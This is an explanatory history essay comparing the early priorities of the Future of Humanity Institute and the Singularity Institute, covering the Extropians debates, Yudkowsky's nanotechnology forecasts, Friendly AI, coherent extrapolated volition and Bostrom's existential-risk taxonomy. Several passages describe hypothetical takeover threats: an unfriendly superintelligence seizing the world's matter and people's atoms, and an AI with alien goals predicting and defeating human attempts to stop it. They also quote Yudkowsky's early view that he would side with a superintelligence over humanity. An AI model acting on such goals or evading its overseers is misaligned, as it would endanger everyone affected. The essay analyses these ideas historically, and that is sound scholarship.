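# All Existential Risks or AI First: Early Priorities at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute

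## The two institutes and the terms they used

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at Oxford University that studied threats to humanity's survival and other questions about its long-term future. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence is a separate American non-profit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, started it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013.

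FHI's researchers studied AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war, the ethics of improving human abilities and some odd problems in probability. The Singularity Institute's top priority was building an AI that would stay beneficial while it improved itself.

### Two small organisations

FHI started with a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, who had made his money in information technology, gave Oxford in 2005. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* that FHI's portion was enough for a few people for three years. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and one of the first hires, wrote the institute's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), when it closed. He counts three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years, and about 40 staff at the peak, shortly before the Covid pandemic. The Oxford school that Martin's gift created gave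 FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year.

The Singularity Institute had no university backing. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the institute's first donations to April 2001, after it had obtained tax-exempt status. In the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 in donations from others, and he remained an important donor until 2015. A single fundraiser doesn't establish yearly income, but these sums suggest that the two institutes were closer in funding than the Future of Humanity Institute's Oxford affiliation would lead one to expect.

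| | Future of Humanity Institute | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Nick Bostrom | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins |
| Dates | June 2005 to 16 April 2024 | 27 July 2000 to the present (as MIRI since 30 January 2013) |
| Place | Oxford | Atlanta area, then the San Francisco Bay Area from February 2005 |
| Legal form | Research group within Oxford University, under the Faculty of Philosophy | Independent non-profit with 501(c)(3) tax-exempt status |
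| Size | 3 researchers and a director at first; about 40 staff at the peak | Yudkowsky as research fellow; first executive director in March 2004, advocacy director in April 2004 |
| Main money | 2005–2016: 60% Oxford Martin School, 20% the reinsurer Amlin, 20% private donors; later the foundation Open Philanthropy | Private donors, with Thiel prominent from 2005–06 to 2015 |
| Sources | Sandberg; Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* | MIRI; Timelines |

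The percentages for FHI add up to 100, so Sandberg's count seems to exclude the European Union grant that paid for FHI's first major project, on human enhancement. This matters because such outside grants greatly affected how the staff spent their time.

The Singularity Institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" on its tax filings for 2000 to 2006. According to MIRI's own history, the founding aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that there would be a problem in aligning such an AI with human values.

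### One mailing list

The people behind both institutes had already spent years arguing with one another on the Extropians email list. Tabarrok (2023), in *a double feature on the extropians*, describes the list's members as techno-optimist, transhumanist libertarians. Transhumanists want to use technology to lengthen human life and enlarge human abilities, and "extropy" is a play on "entropy", the tendency of things to run down. Ough notes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom and Sandberg were both members. Yudkowsky was a subscriber by November 1996, aged 17. In a message that month, Yudkowsky (1996) told someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine that technologies for enhancing intelligence were far more powerful.

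The economist Robin Hanson organised the best-documented of these arguments. It concerned the "singularity" of Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who expected technology to produce superhuman intelligence within decades, with unforeseeable results. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson drew up a list of 34 people, and 13 of them wrote comments. Vinge answered the comments, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list in September 1998.

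Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky were among the thirteen. Judging by Vinge's replies, Bostrom treated the singularity as one scenario among several and thought that people could work out a fair amount about how superhuman minds would behave. Hanson made the same point, arguing that a mind that has reached the human level can understand higher levels at least in outline. Sandberg wrote about how quickly new technology spreads from those who have it to those who don't. Yudkowsky argued that the singularity was both good and close to inevitable. Vinge found this appealing and distrusted it for that reason, since many successful ideologies have combined the same two claims.

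Yudkowsky, who later became an advocate of AI safety, wrote that he would side with the singularity in a conflict with humanity: "I'm with Them". He reasoned that if there are truths about morality, a superintelligence is better placed than people to find and act on them. He thought programmers who impose goals on it only make matters worse, because the words in a goal can shift their meaning. For example, the goal "serve humans" would not protect people if the machine came to count robots as humans.

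In December 1998 Yudkowsky called Bostrom's proposal to build a moral system into an AI "exactly the wrong answer", since Bostrom had also granted that a sufficiently intelligent machine could recognise good and bad for itself. Bostrom (1998) stood by both statements. He argued that a superintelligence could certainly work out what people mean by "good" and how they intend the word to apply, but that its makers would still have to give it its values, because a mind can understand a moral code without following it. In the exchange with Vinge, Bostrom had already imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, and found nothing implausible in it except that anyone would choose to build one.

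The following March, another subscriber, Billy Brown, doubted that so powerful a machine would bother about its supply of atoms. Bostrom (1999) questioned this in the thread *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He argued that if the machine were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, everyone could die, unless people had been wise enough to make it ethical first.

In 1998 and 1999 the future director of the Future of Humanity Institute was warning about AI, while the future founder of the Singularity Institute was resisting the remedy. The split between the two organisations therefore can't be explained simply by which founders feared AI.

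The tone was mostly friendly. When Yudkowsky complimented Bostrom on imagining AIs that were properly alien, Bostrom (1999) asked whether this meant he might one day join Yudkowsky's list of "semi-sane persons". They continued to disagree about whether a superintelligence would have goals at all, since Bostrom could make no sense of intelligent behaviour without a purpose. They also disagreed about whether a rational mind ever deliberately changes its most basic values. Bostrom thought it did not, and Yudkowsky replied that people do so every time they change religion, as Bostrom's message of 1 March 1999 records. Sandberg and Yudkowsky were still arguing in January 2001, about how far success at optimising depends on regularities in the world. Sandberg (2001) conceded one of Yudkowsky's points and continued the debate.

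By then Yudkowsky's circle had a second list, SL4, which opened in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from a scale Yudkowsky had devised for ideas about the future. Yudkowsky (2000) explained that the scale measured what a person could accept calmly, not just what the person knew about.

The connection continued after the Singularity Institute was founded. Bostrom sent a paper on human extinction to the Extropians list in May 2001, and nine months later Atkins (2002), signing for the Singularity Institute, recommended it to the list as one of the more definitive works in the area. In June 2006 Yudkowsky posted two draft chapters on SL4, written for a book that Bostrom was editing, and asked readers to look for gross mistakes. A reply from Hibbard (2006) includes the request.

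### The vocabulary

Bostrom (2001) introduced the term *existential risk* in *Existential Risks*, and defined such risks in the abstract as threats that endanger the survival of intelligent life or "could ruin the potential of human civilization for all time to come". An asteroid big enough to kill everyone is the obvious example. The second half of the definition also covers disasters with survivors, if the loss of potential is permanent. In the published version, Bostrom (2002) distinguished existential risks from global risks that humanity could endure, such as a worldwide recession, moderate global warming or a dark age that eventually ends.

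A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity would recover. Every existential risk is therefore also a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophic risks are not existential. The influenza of 1918, for example, killed tens of millions of people but never came close to ending the species. The choice of term can change how dangers are ranked. Someone who counts expected deaths this century may put pandemics first, while someone who cares mainly about permanent loss has to consider how likely each danger is to prevent recovery, and may rank a less probable danger above a more probable one.

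*Superintelligence* means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of machines with "general intellectual capabilities far outstripping those of humans". Because the capabilities must be general, a program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify, whereas one that outdid the best physicists, generals and novelists at their own work would.

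The *intelligence explosion* is the hypothesis that an AI able to improve itself would quickly become superintelligent. The statistician I. J. Good put it forward in 1965, and some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that an AI needs a year to double its own ability, and that each doubling lets it complete the next one in half the time. The doublings then take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and since

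1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2,

ability grows without limit before the end of the second year. Real machines would run into physical limits, but they might be far beyond human beings by then.

In 1998 Hanson objected that the calculation assumes, without saying so, that every improvement is as hard as the one before, when designers usually find the easy improvements first. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, the added ability only offsets the added difficulty, and the doublings continue at one a year, which is fast growth but not an explosion. Hanson also observed, in the posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), that computer processors had become enormously faster over the century while the rate of progress had barely changed. Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to make a difference. Neither could settle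 the question with the evidence available then, and much about the urgency of AI depends on the answer.

"Singularity" sometimes meant this explosion and sometimes meant other things. In a July 2001 message, Yudkowsky complained that people had confused it with a graph of world population that runs off to infinity in 2029. He said the word really meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of our predictions.

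*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's term for a self-improving AI designed so that its goals stay beneficial to humanity. The capital F distinguishes this technical sense from ordinary friendliness. A Friendly AI told to cure diseases would still try to make patients well, in the way they would want, after rewriting its own program many times. An unfriendly one might eliminate disease by killing the patients.

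Around 2000, many of the same people feared *molecular nanotechnology*, a hypothetical way of manufacturing things atom by atom, at least as much as AI. The usual fear was that a microscopic machine would build copies of itself from whatever was around it, and that the copies would do the same. The Singularity Institute's first plans aimed to develop AI before this technology arrived.

Two further subjects belong mostly to Oxford. *Human enhancement* is the use of medicine or technology to raise human capacities above the normal range. A drug that restores memory in a patient with dementia is a treatment, but it counts as enhancement when a healthy student takes it before an examination. *Anthropics* is the study of how to reason from evidence that is filtered by the fact that someone must exist to observe it. Suppose asteroids kill everything on 900 of 1,000 planets before any creature can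 build a telescope. Astronomers on the other 100 will see no such impact in their planet's history and might well conclude that their kind of planet is safe. But the lack of impacts is very little evidence of safety, since nobody could have survived to observe the alternative. Humans have a similar problem when they estimate their chance of extinction from the fact that it has never happened.

### Three meanings of "priority"

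When someone says that AI was the Singularity Institute's priority and that FHI had many priorities, "priority" can refer to belief, work or message. Belief is which danger the people in an organisation think is greatest. Work is what they spend their time on and publish. Message is what they tell outsiders, including donors.

An organisation's view of the greatest danger can differ from what it works on and what it tells the public, without anyone being dishonest. For example, the three people in a small town's safety office might all think that the old dam above the town is by far the worst danger. The county funds only fire inspections, so they spend four days a week checking extinguishers. Their leaflets are about heatwaves, because residents can look in on elderly neighbours but can do nothing about a dam. Someone reading the timesheets would conclude that the office feared fire most,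 and someone reading the leaflets would conclude that it feared heat. To learn about the dam, one would have to ask the staff in private, or see how they spent their time once they had unrestricted funding.

Sandberg recalls that in FHI's early years its members sometimes had to research less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Outside academics sat on the panels that appointed new researchers, which also limited whom FHI could hire. Sandberg quotes a comment from the time that without enough private money "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that it would be a pity if donors then took the less relevant work as a reason not to give. The comment was part of a plea for donations, so it deserves some suspicion. Sandberg gave the same account in 2024, when he had no institute left to raise money for, though he was a loyal insider. If the account is right, FHI's early publications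 are a poor guide to what its staff feared.

A similar gap existed at the Singularity Institute in California. Until 2006, its tax filings named a single purpose. According to Timelines, the filings from 2007 added support for research and the building of a research community, and those from 2010 added improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology in general. Developing safe AI still came first in each version, but MIRI's history of 2006 to 2012 is largely about other work, including an annual conference and Yudkowsky's long series of essays on human reasoning and morality as well as AI. The conference covered subjects such as robotics and regenerative medicine, so someone who knew the institute only from the conference programme could have taken it for a general society of futurists.

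The familiar contrast, all existential risks at Oxford and AI first at the Singularity Institute, could therefore have more than one explanation. If the two institutes disagreed about the risks, Bostrom and Yudkowsky should have ranked the dangers differently in their writing. If funding restricted what FHI worked on, its work should have shifted once its money had fewer conditions attached. If the difference was strategic, the two groups may have feared much the same thing but chosen different ways of getting others to take it seriously.

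## 1999 to 2004: the Singularity Institute chooses AI in a race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky chose AI by comparing it with other dangers. In 1999 he expected a war fought with molecular nanotechnology to kill most, and perhaps all, of humanity. He wanted to build a superintelligence quickly because he could think of nothing else that might prevent that war in time.

### The forecasts of 1999

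On 5 January 1999, aged 19, Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list that nanotechnology was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He thought a country could develop it with less visible preparation, would gain more by using it, and would have a better chance of winning with a surprise attack. The threat of retaliation would therefore not prevent war, and a nuclear power that saw a rival getting ahead might strike first. Some enthusiasts hoped for "active shields", defensive machines that would hunt down rogue ones. Yudkowsky thought these might cope with an accident but would always lose to machines designed as weapons.

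Billy Brown replied that a nuclear war would set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades but would not end civilisation. Yudkowsky found this somewhat reassuring, but he doubted that the survivors would do any better on their second attempt, since he expected the means of making nanotechnology to return quickly.

Yudkowsky's best-known estimates come from a message he wrote on or shortly before 25 March 1999, when another subscriber, den Otter, quoted it. He gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". His realistic dates were before 2015 for "nanowar" and 2020 for an AI that improved itself to superhuman level. His earliest date for nanowar was 2003, and his most optimistic date for his own AI project was 2006. In both cases nanowar came before the AI, so the AI would be too late unless someone sped it up.

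Den Otter thought superintelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology, the reverse of Yudkowsky's view. He called nanoweapons "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", but thought nobody could predict or resist a superintelligence. He wanted to delay AI by almost any means and escape into space in the meantime. Yudkowsky answered the same day that a self-sufficient colony was out of reach and that a future with neither technology had practically no chance. He thought this left a choice between nanomachines, which would certainly not spare anyone, and a superintelligence, which might. He concluded that people should create a superintelligence as fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

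That conclusion makes sense only if the alternative is almost certain death. When Lyle Burkhead told the list that it sounded as out of touch as the Scientologists, Yudkowsky replied that no "mysterious protective field" guards humanity from its own mistakes, and that if a 1% chance of destruction is possible, so is 70% or 95%. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks high numbers are absurd in themselves, but it gives no reason to believe the right number is 70%.

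The fear extended beyond one mailing list. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published a long essay in Wired about his alarm at genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots.

### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky (1999) turned the forecast into a book-length programme, *The Plan to Singularity*, which described how to get from the present to a smarter-than-human mind and proposed an institute to do it. He posted version 1.0 to three mailing lists on 1 January 2000. The target for finishing was 2010, with 2005 "being preferable". He said these dates were deadlines, not predictions, and were chosen to get AI into the world before "other, more destructive technologies".

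He found the deadlines by estimating when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. He had put the halfway point at 2012, then moved it to 2010 or earlier after a series of laboratory results and new investment. He expected AI in 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, in 2040.

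These dates ruled out the options that many transhumanists found less frightening. Some wanted to enhance human intelligence, so that the first superhuman minds would at least have started out human. Yudkowsky had answered in April 1999 that this "just takes too damn long", because a major enhancement has to begin in infancy. In July he added that ordinary people would not have access to uploading until 2060, so its supporters would have to prevent nanowar for 45 years. He expected AI only about ten years after nanotechnology, and thought money and programmers could speed it up.

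The plan for doing so was modest at first. Volunteers would write the core of an AI as free, open-source software, as they had written Linux. It would be useful for finding bugs in other people's programs, and an industry would grow around it. The resulting improvements would be used to build a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. Yudkowsky thought that about $100,000 would be enough to start and that $300,000 would fund the project for at least three years.

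Yudkowsky also planned for other dangers. He wrote that a nuclear war would probably not wipe out humanity but might set it back ten to fifty years, after which the survivors would face the same race again. He therefore suggested storing knowledge of AI and computing where it could survive such a war. If nanotechnology came first, he wanted people living in space stations away from any fighting, and a crude AI design ready to run on the immensely powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible.

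Yudkowsky chose among projects by asking how much an action would change the probability of each outcome, and how much better one outcome was than another. Under this rule, a large danger does not deserve effort if the effort would change nothing, and a recoverable disaster counts for much less than extinction. He ranked AI first because he thought a small group could change when it arrived.

The forecast was the weak point. Yudkowsky admitted that he found it hard to picture how a nanotechnological war would develop, and that he could find no account of the stages the technology would go through or how long each would take. He relied on two essays and a discussion on the Extropians list.

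### The ordering argument

After the institute had opened, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the argument its clearest form in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He started from the claim that people cannot stop technology altogether and can only influence what comes first. He warned that the hope of escaping all risk leads to bad choices. For example, a policy might have a 5% chance of eliminating the risk and a 95% chance of leaving humanity with a 90% risk of extinction. Its total risk is 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90), but some people would prefer it to a policy with a definite 20% risk of extinction because it offers a chance of avoiding danger entirely.

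Yudkowsky also argued that success with AI would help with nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would help with AI. A Friendly AI employed in a nanotechnology laboratory could work hard on defences and refuse to design weapons. A superintelligent one might become what he called a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the whole solar system, and block any attempt to attack someone. Safe nanotechnology would provide no comparable help in giving an AI good goals. Yudkowsky believed that AI was the safer technology too, but he pointed out that his argument did not depend on this.

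He had another reason not to wait, unrelated to nanotechnology. As computers get more powerful, programmers need less insight to create an AI, but they need just as much to make it Friendly. Delay therefore lets less capable people build an AI that may not be safe. With enough computing power, he thought, any good hacker might create an AI, or someone might create one by accident.

Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford and two years away from founding FHI, reached nearly the same conclusion in his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably develop it sooner or later, so humanity will have to face that risk regardless. A superintelligence could help reduce other existential risks, such as the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism. Humanity may therefore avoid those risks if superintelligence comes first, rather than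 having to survive nanotechnology and then superintelligence. Bostrom concluded that the total risk is lowest if people develop superintelligence as soon as possible but with great care.

In *Existential Risks*, he had already described one way this could work. There is likely to be a dangerous period between the first destructive self-copying machines and adequate defences against them, and a superintelligence would shorten it by speeding up the research.

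Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that nanotechnology has a 30% chance of destroying humanity and AI a 40% chance, and that a Friendly AI removes the nanotechnology risk completely. If AI comes first, humanity has to survive only AI, and its chance is 60%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance is

0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, or 42%.

Building AI first raises humanity's chance of survival by 18 percentage points, even though AI is the more dangerous technology in this example. But hurrying might make the AI less safe. If it raises the AI risk above 58%, the chance of survival falls below the 42% that humanity would have had by letting nanotechnology come first and building the AI carefully afterwards.

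The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the AI risk above which hurrying does more harm than good.

| Assumption | Survival, AI first | Survival, nanotechnology first | Limit on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 42% | 58% |
| Nanotechnology risk is 70% | 60% | 18% | 82% |
| Nanotechnology risk is 1% | 60% | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| Friendly AI removes only half of the nanotechnology risk | 51% | 42% | about 51% |
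| Nanotechnology makes computers so powerful that the later AI risk rises to 50% | 60% | 35% | 65% |

If Yudkowsky blamed nanotechnology for nearly all of humanity's danger in March 1999, he put the risk from it at close to 70%. A risk that high explains why he cared so little about the odds that an AI would be hostile. If the nanotechnology risk were 1%, hurrying to build AI would be worthwhile only if it added less than one percentage point to the danger from AI.

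The argument also depends on the claim that nobody can permanently prevent superintelligence. If humanity could refuse to build it, only the 30% risk from nanotechnology would remain in the original example, and the 70% chance of survival would be higher than if both technologies arrived, in either order.

Both men accepted the argument, so it can't explain their differences. Bostrom offered it as one consideration in a short paper that he lists on his website as "cursory notes". Yudkowsky intended to build superintelligence himself, so he also had to believe that a few people with a few hundred thousand dollars could make it arrive years earlier.

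### What the institute set out to build

The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, and by September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete. He now thought a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had supposed, so a private research team could take the place of the open-source volunteers and the AI industry in his plan.

The institute's tax form gave its only purpose as creating a Friendly and self-improving AI, and did not mention the dangers that had made the project seem urgent. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* (April 2001), Yudkowsky described the long-term purpose in almost the same way, as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first mind beyond human level. For the time being, the institute was analysing the problem and promoting Friendly AI to other AI projects. He did not mention the space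 stations or time capsules among its activities.

*Creating Friendly AI*, which came out that June, was the institute's main work on the problem. Yudkowsky assumed that nobody could restrain a superintelligence by force, and he ruled out any method that relied on the AI being stupid or misinformed, so safety had to come from the AI's goals. Because the programmers might be wrong, he wanted the AI to treat their instructions as evidence about the right goal rather than as final, much as a scientist treats a reading from an instrument that might be faulty. The AI could then correct a mistake in its goals without seeing the correction as an attack on them.

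He also described a safeguard called "controlled ascent". The program would count the improvements it made to itself while no programmer was watching. After 50,000, it would stop working on its long-term growth and call for help. If it still reached 51,000, it would suspend itself until the programmers arrived. Like the rest of the design, this safeguard works only if the AI already wants it to work, as Yudkowsky acknowledged: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

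He expected that making an AI Friendly would take great understanding but at most a tenth as many hours of programming as the rest of the AI, so a careful team could keep up with a careless one.

K. Eric Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, an American nanotechnology non-profit, and his book *Engines of Creation* had made molecular nanotechnology famous. He praised *Creating Friendly AI* for filling in "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future".

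The institute had not begun to program anything, and some readers complained about this when the journalist Declan McCullagh profiled Yudkowsky in *Wired* (*Making HAL Your Pal*, 2001). Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* that the institute openly admitted to having no code and was begging for the money to start writing some. He added that he was not necessarily predicting a high probability of success, but had chosen the actions that gave the highest probability available.

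The first software project was Flare, a programming language meant to help build the AI. In April 2001 Yudkowsky said work could not start until the institute had at least one full-time person to run it. The institute formally launched the project in July under Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled it in 2003.

### From rescue to danger

Yudkowsky's early confidence had rested on his belief of 1998 that a superintelligence would discover any moral truths there were and act on them.

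By April 2001, Yudkowsky was no longer certain that "superintelligent meant super-ethical" (Yudkowsky, 2000). In a revised edition of *The Singularitarian Principles*, his creed for supporters of the Singularity, he still called this probably true, but he now counted it as unknown whether such ethics would look like kindness and love to a human being. He even considered that superintelligences might break people up for spare atoms and be right to do so, in which case people who understood the issues equally well would agree.

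In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky moved part of the way to his later view. He classed unfriendly AI as an existential risk and devoted most of the text to designing an AI's goals, which would have been pointless if any intelligent system developed good goals on its own. But he also argued at length against the idea that an AI would naturally rebel. He argued that selfishness and the abuse of power are products of human evolution, and that a designed mind need not have them. He still ranked nanotechnology as more dangerous than AI.

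The argument about evolution is a good reply to films in which robots resent their masters. It is much less reassuring if a machine feels no resentment but has some other goal, such as making park benches, in Bostrom's example. Such a machine could learn everything about why people value their lives and use that knowledge only to predict how they will try to stop it.

Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky fully accepted that a superintelligence need not follow human morality, a change that Timelines calls his "naturalistic awakening". His language also changed. In the announcement that the Foresight Institute (2004) carried in June 2004, he described a Friendly AI as a "recursively self-improving optimization process", which means a process that pushes the world towards whatever target it has, whether or not that target is good.

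This undercut the case for hurrying even if the nanotechnology forecast was right. Suppose that an AI built before anyone understands how to give it good goals has a 90% chance of killing everyone. In the original example, building it first leaves a 10% chance of survival, while letting nanotechnology come first and building the AI carefully later leaves a 42% chance, so it would be disastrous to follow Yudkowsky's advice of March 1999 to build an AI almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

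It did not give him a reason to work on something else, because he still believed that other people would eventually build a superintelligence and that growing computing power made this easier every year. The institute was still in a race, but now against careless AI programmers. He had already written in 2001 that with enough computing power humanity might survive ten leading AI projects but not a hundred, because a single project that ignored Friendliness could build a superintelligence first.

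In practice, the institute was now looking for people and working out what the AI should be for, rather than building it. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract by writing a book about rational thinking.

### What should a Friendly AI want?

Yudkowsky answered in May 2004 with an essay first called *Collective Volition* and later *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). He presented it as an update to the part of the theory that describes the objective. In 2001 he had mostly discussed how an AI could hold a goal and correct it, and he now proposed where the goal should come from.

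The proposal was for the AI to predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were more like the people they wished to be, rather than for programmers to write down a list of human values. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (LessWrong is a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009), the AI would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the wishes that converge. Suppose a town wants to drain a marsh because its people think the air there causes fever. An AI that followed their stated wish would drain the marsh, even though many of them might prefer to keep it and use window screens if they knew that mosquitoes carried the disease.

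His hopes of 1998 had rested on the assumption that there were moral truths which any sufficiently intelligent mind would find and obey. The essay removed that assumption by taking its standard from human beings, which also meant that the programmers would not be imposing their own opinions on everyone else.

The proposal had serious problems: human wishes might not converge, however much people learned, and nobody knew how to write the program. Yudkowsky, as quoted on LessWrong, said the task would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" with ordinary programming skills. He considered the essay obsolete almost immediately, partly because he had confused the question of how an AI should start deciding what to do with the question of what sort of world would be pleasant to live in.

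Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, still thought the collective volition theory improved on the institute's earlier guidelines. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) noted that the guidelines had relied on words such as "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, and that the new theory no longer did. He complained that it still neglected politics before the singularity. An institute that expected to build the first superintelligence itself could treat politics as a distraction, but politics would help decide whose wishes counted if a government or a large company built it.

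### After the nanotechnology forecast failed

The war did not come in 2003 or by 2015. Yudkowsky had put the chance that nanotechnology would arrive after 2020 at 5% at most. As of December 2026, nobody has built the self-copying machines he feared, and powerful AI came first, without his help.

By 2004, people were publicly questioning part of the fear of nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's June newsletter, which carried Yudkowsky's announcement, also reported a paper by Chris Phoenix and Drexler under the heading "Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators". The paper dealt with machines that escape control. It did not address Yudkowsky's main worry, since he had always thought deliberate military use far more likely and more deadly, but it showed that the best-known writer on nanotechnology wanted to reduce the alarm.

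Without the forecast, little of the case for speed remains. The belief that a small institute could bring superintelligence forward to 2005 or 2010 was also wrong.

Other parts of the argument still hold. A benevolent superintelligence could help against pandemics or nuclear war just as well as against nanotechnology. The point about computing power never depended on nanotechnology, and it gives even someone who wants AI to come late a reason to start safety research early. And once Yudkowsky had concluded that an AI would not be good by default, the danger from AI was a sufficient reason to work on AI.

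These are reasons to make AI a high priority, perhaps the highest, but they don't show that it should be the only one. A Friendly AI can protect humanity only if humanity survives until superintelligence arrives, and the longer that takes, the more the other dangers matter. In 2004, someone who expected superintelligence within ten years could reasonably ignore most of them, but someone who expected it in sixty years would have had to compare what an additional researcher could achieve on AI with what they could achieve on, say, engineered diseases. Yudkowsky had made a comparison of this kind in 1999, using dates that proved wrong. His later argument for putting AI ahead of everything else, published in 2008, relied instead on how quickly an AI could improve itself.

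## 2001 to 2005: Bostrom's list of existential risks and his rule for choosing among them

While Yudkowsky had compared AI mainly with nanotechnology, Bostrom tried to list everything that could permanently ruin humanity's future. He presented his list in April 2001 at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto, and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute was among those who commented on it. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published his paper *Existential Risks* in March 2002, after peer review, when he was in Yale's philosophy department.

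### Scope and intensity

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom measured a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity can be endurable, if the victims can recover or cope, or terminal, if it kills them or cripples them for good. Combining scope and intensity gives six types of risk. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a life sentence in prison is personal and terminal, and the genocide of one people is local and terminal. A Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for ten years would be global, but Bostrom classed it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

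Bostrom defines existential risks as those that are both global and terminal, which includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. He would therefore count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never got beyond its present technology, even if nobody died early. Someone who would be content with a million more years of ordinary human life has no reason to agree that this would be a catastrophe.

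Bostrom judged risks by subjective probability, the best estimate people can make with what they know. Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule the disaster out at the time. By the same standard, his list could include machines that nobody had built yet alongside existing nuclear arsenals.

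*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of a book of criticism called *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the bar far too high in this definition and demoted the worst violence in history to a lesser category. Bostrom did write that the world wars and the great plagues were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the viewpoint of humanity as a whole. He also wrote that calling a risk endurable doesn't make it acceptable or minor. The definition can't show that permanent losses matter more than recoverable ones, so he needed a separate moral argument, which he published in 2003.

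### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted the risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the definitions use the word "posthumanity", by which he meant a society where technology has given people much longer lives and much greater abilities.

| Class | What happens | Entries, in Bostrom's order |
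|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology; nuclear war; shutdown of the simulation we live in; badly programmed superintelligence; engineered disease; nanotechnology accident; something unforeseen; physics disaster; natural disease; asteroid or comet; runaway global warming |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity | Resource depletion or ecological destruction; a world government or other static society that stops progress; evolution towards lower intelligence; technology that proves too difficult; something unforeseen |
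| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises only a sliver of what was possible and desirable | Takeover by an uploaded human mind; flawed superintelligence; repressive world regime; something unforeseen |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value | Evolution that erodes our values; destruction by aliens; something unforeseen |

The order within each class is roughly Bostrom's order of probability, though he offered it as a starting point for discussion.

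Bostrom put nanotechnology first because, like Yudkowsky, he expected the weapons to be easier to build than the defences, in which case a single malicious person might be able to destroy everyone. Nuclear war came second. He wasn't sure it could kill everybody, but he still listed it because its effects on the climate were uncertain, future arsenals might exceed those of the Cold War, and survivors might never rebuild civilisation.

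The simulation entry depends on another of Bostrom's arguments. If future civilisations run enormous numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours may be simulated, and whoever runs a simulation could switch it off. Bostrom knew that some readers would find this risk frivolous next to nuclear war, but he thought it would be dishonest to leave it out unless someone refuted the argument.

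A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth on Bostrom's list. In his example, its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The makers have mistakenly made a means (getting more computing power) into the machine's highest goal. Bostrom referred readers to a draft of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for further analysis. He thought a conventional war between people and robots of about human intelligence, as shown in films, was extremely unlikely.

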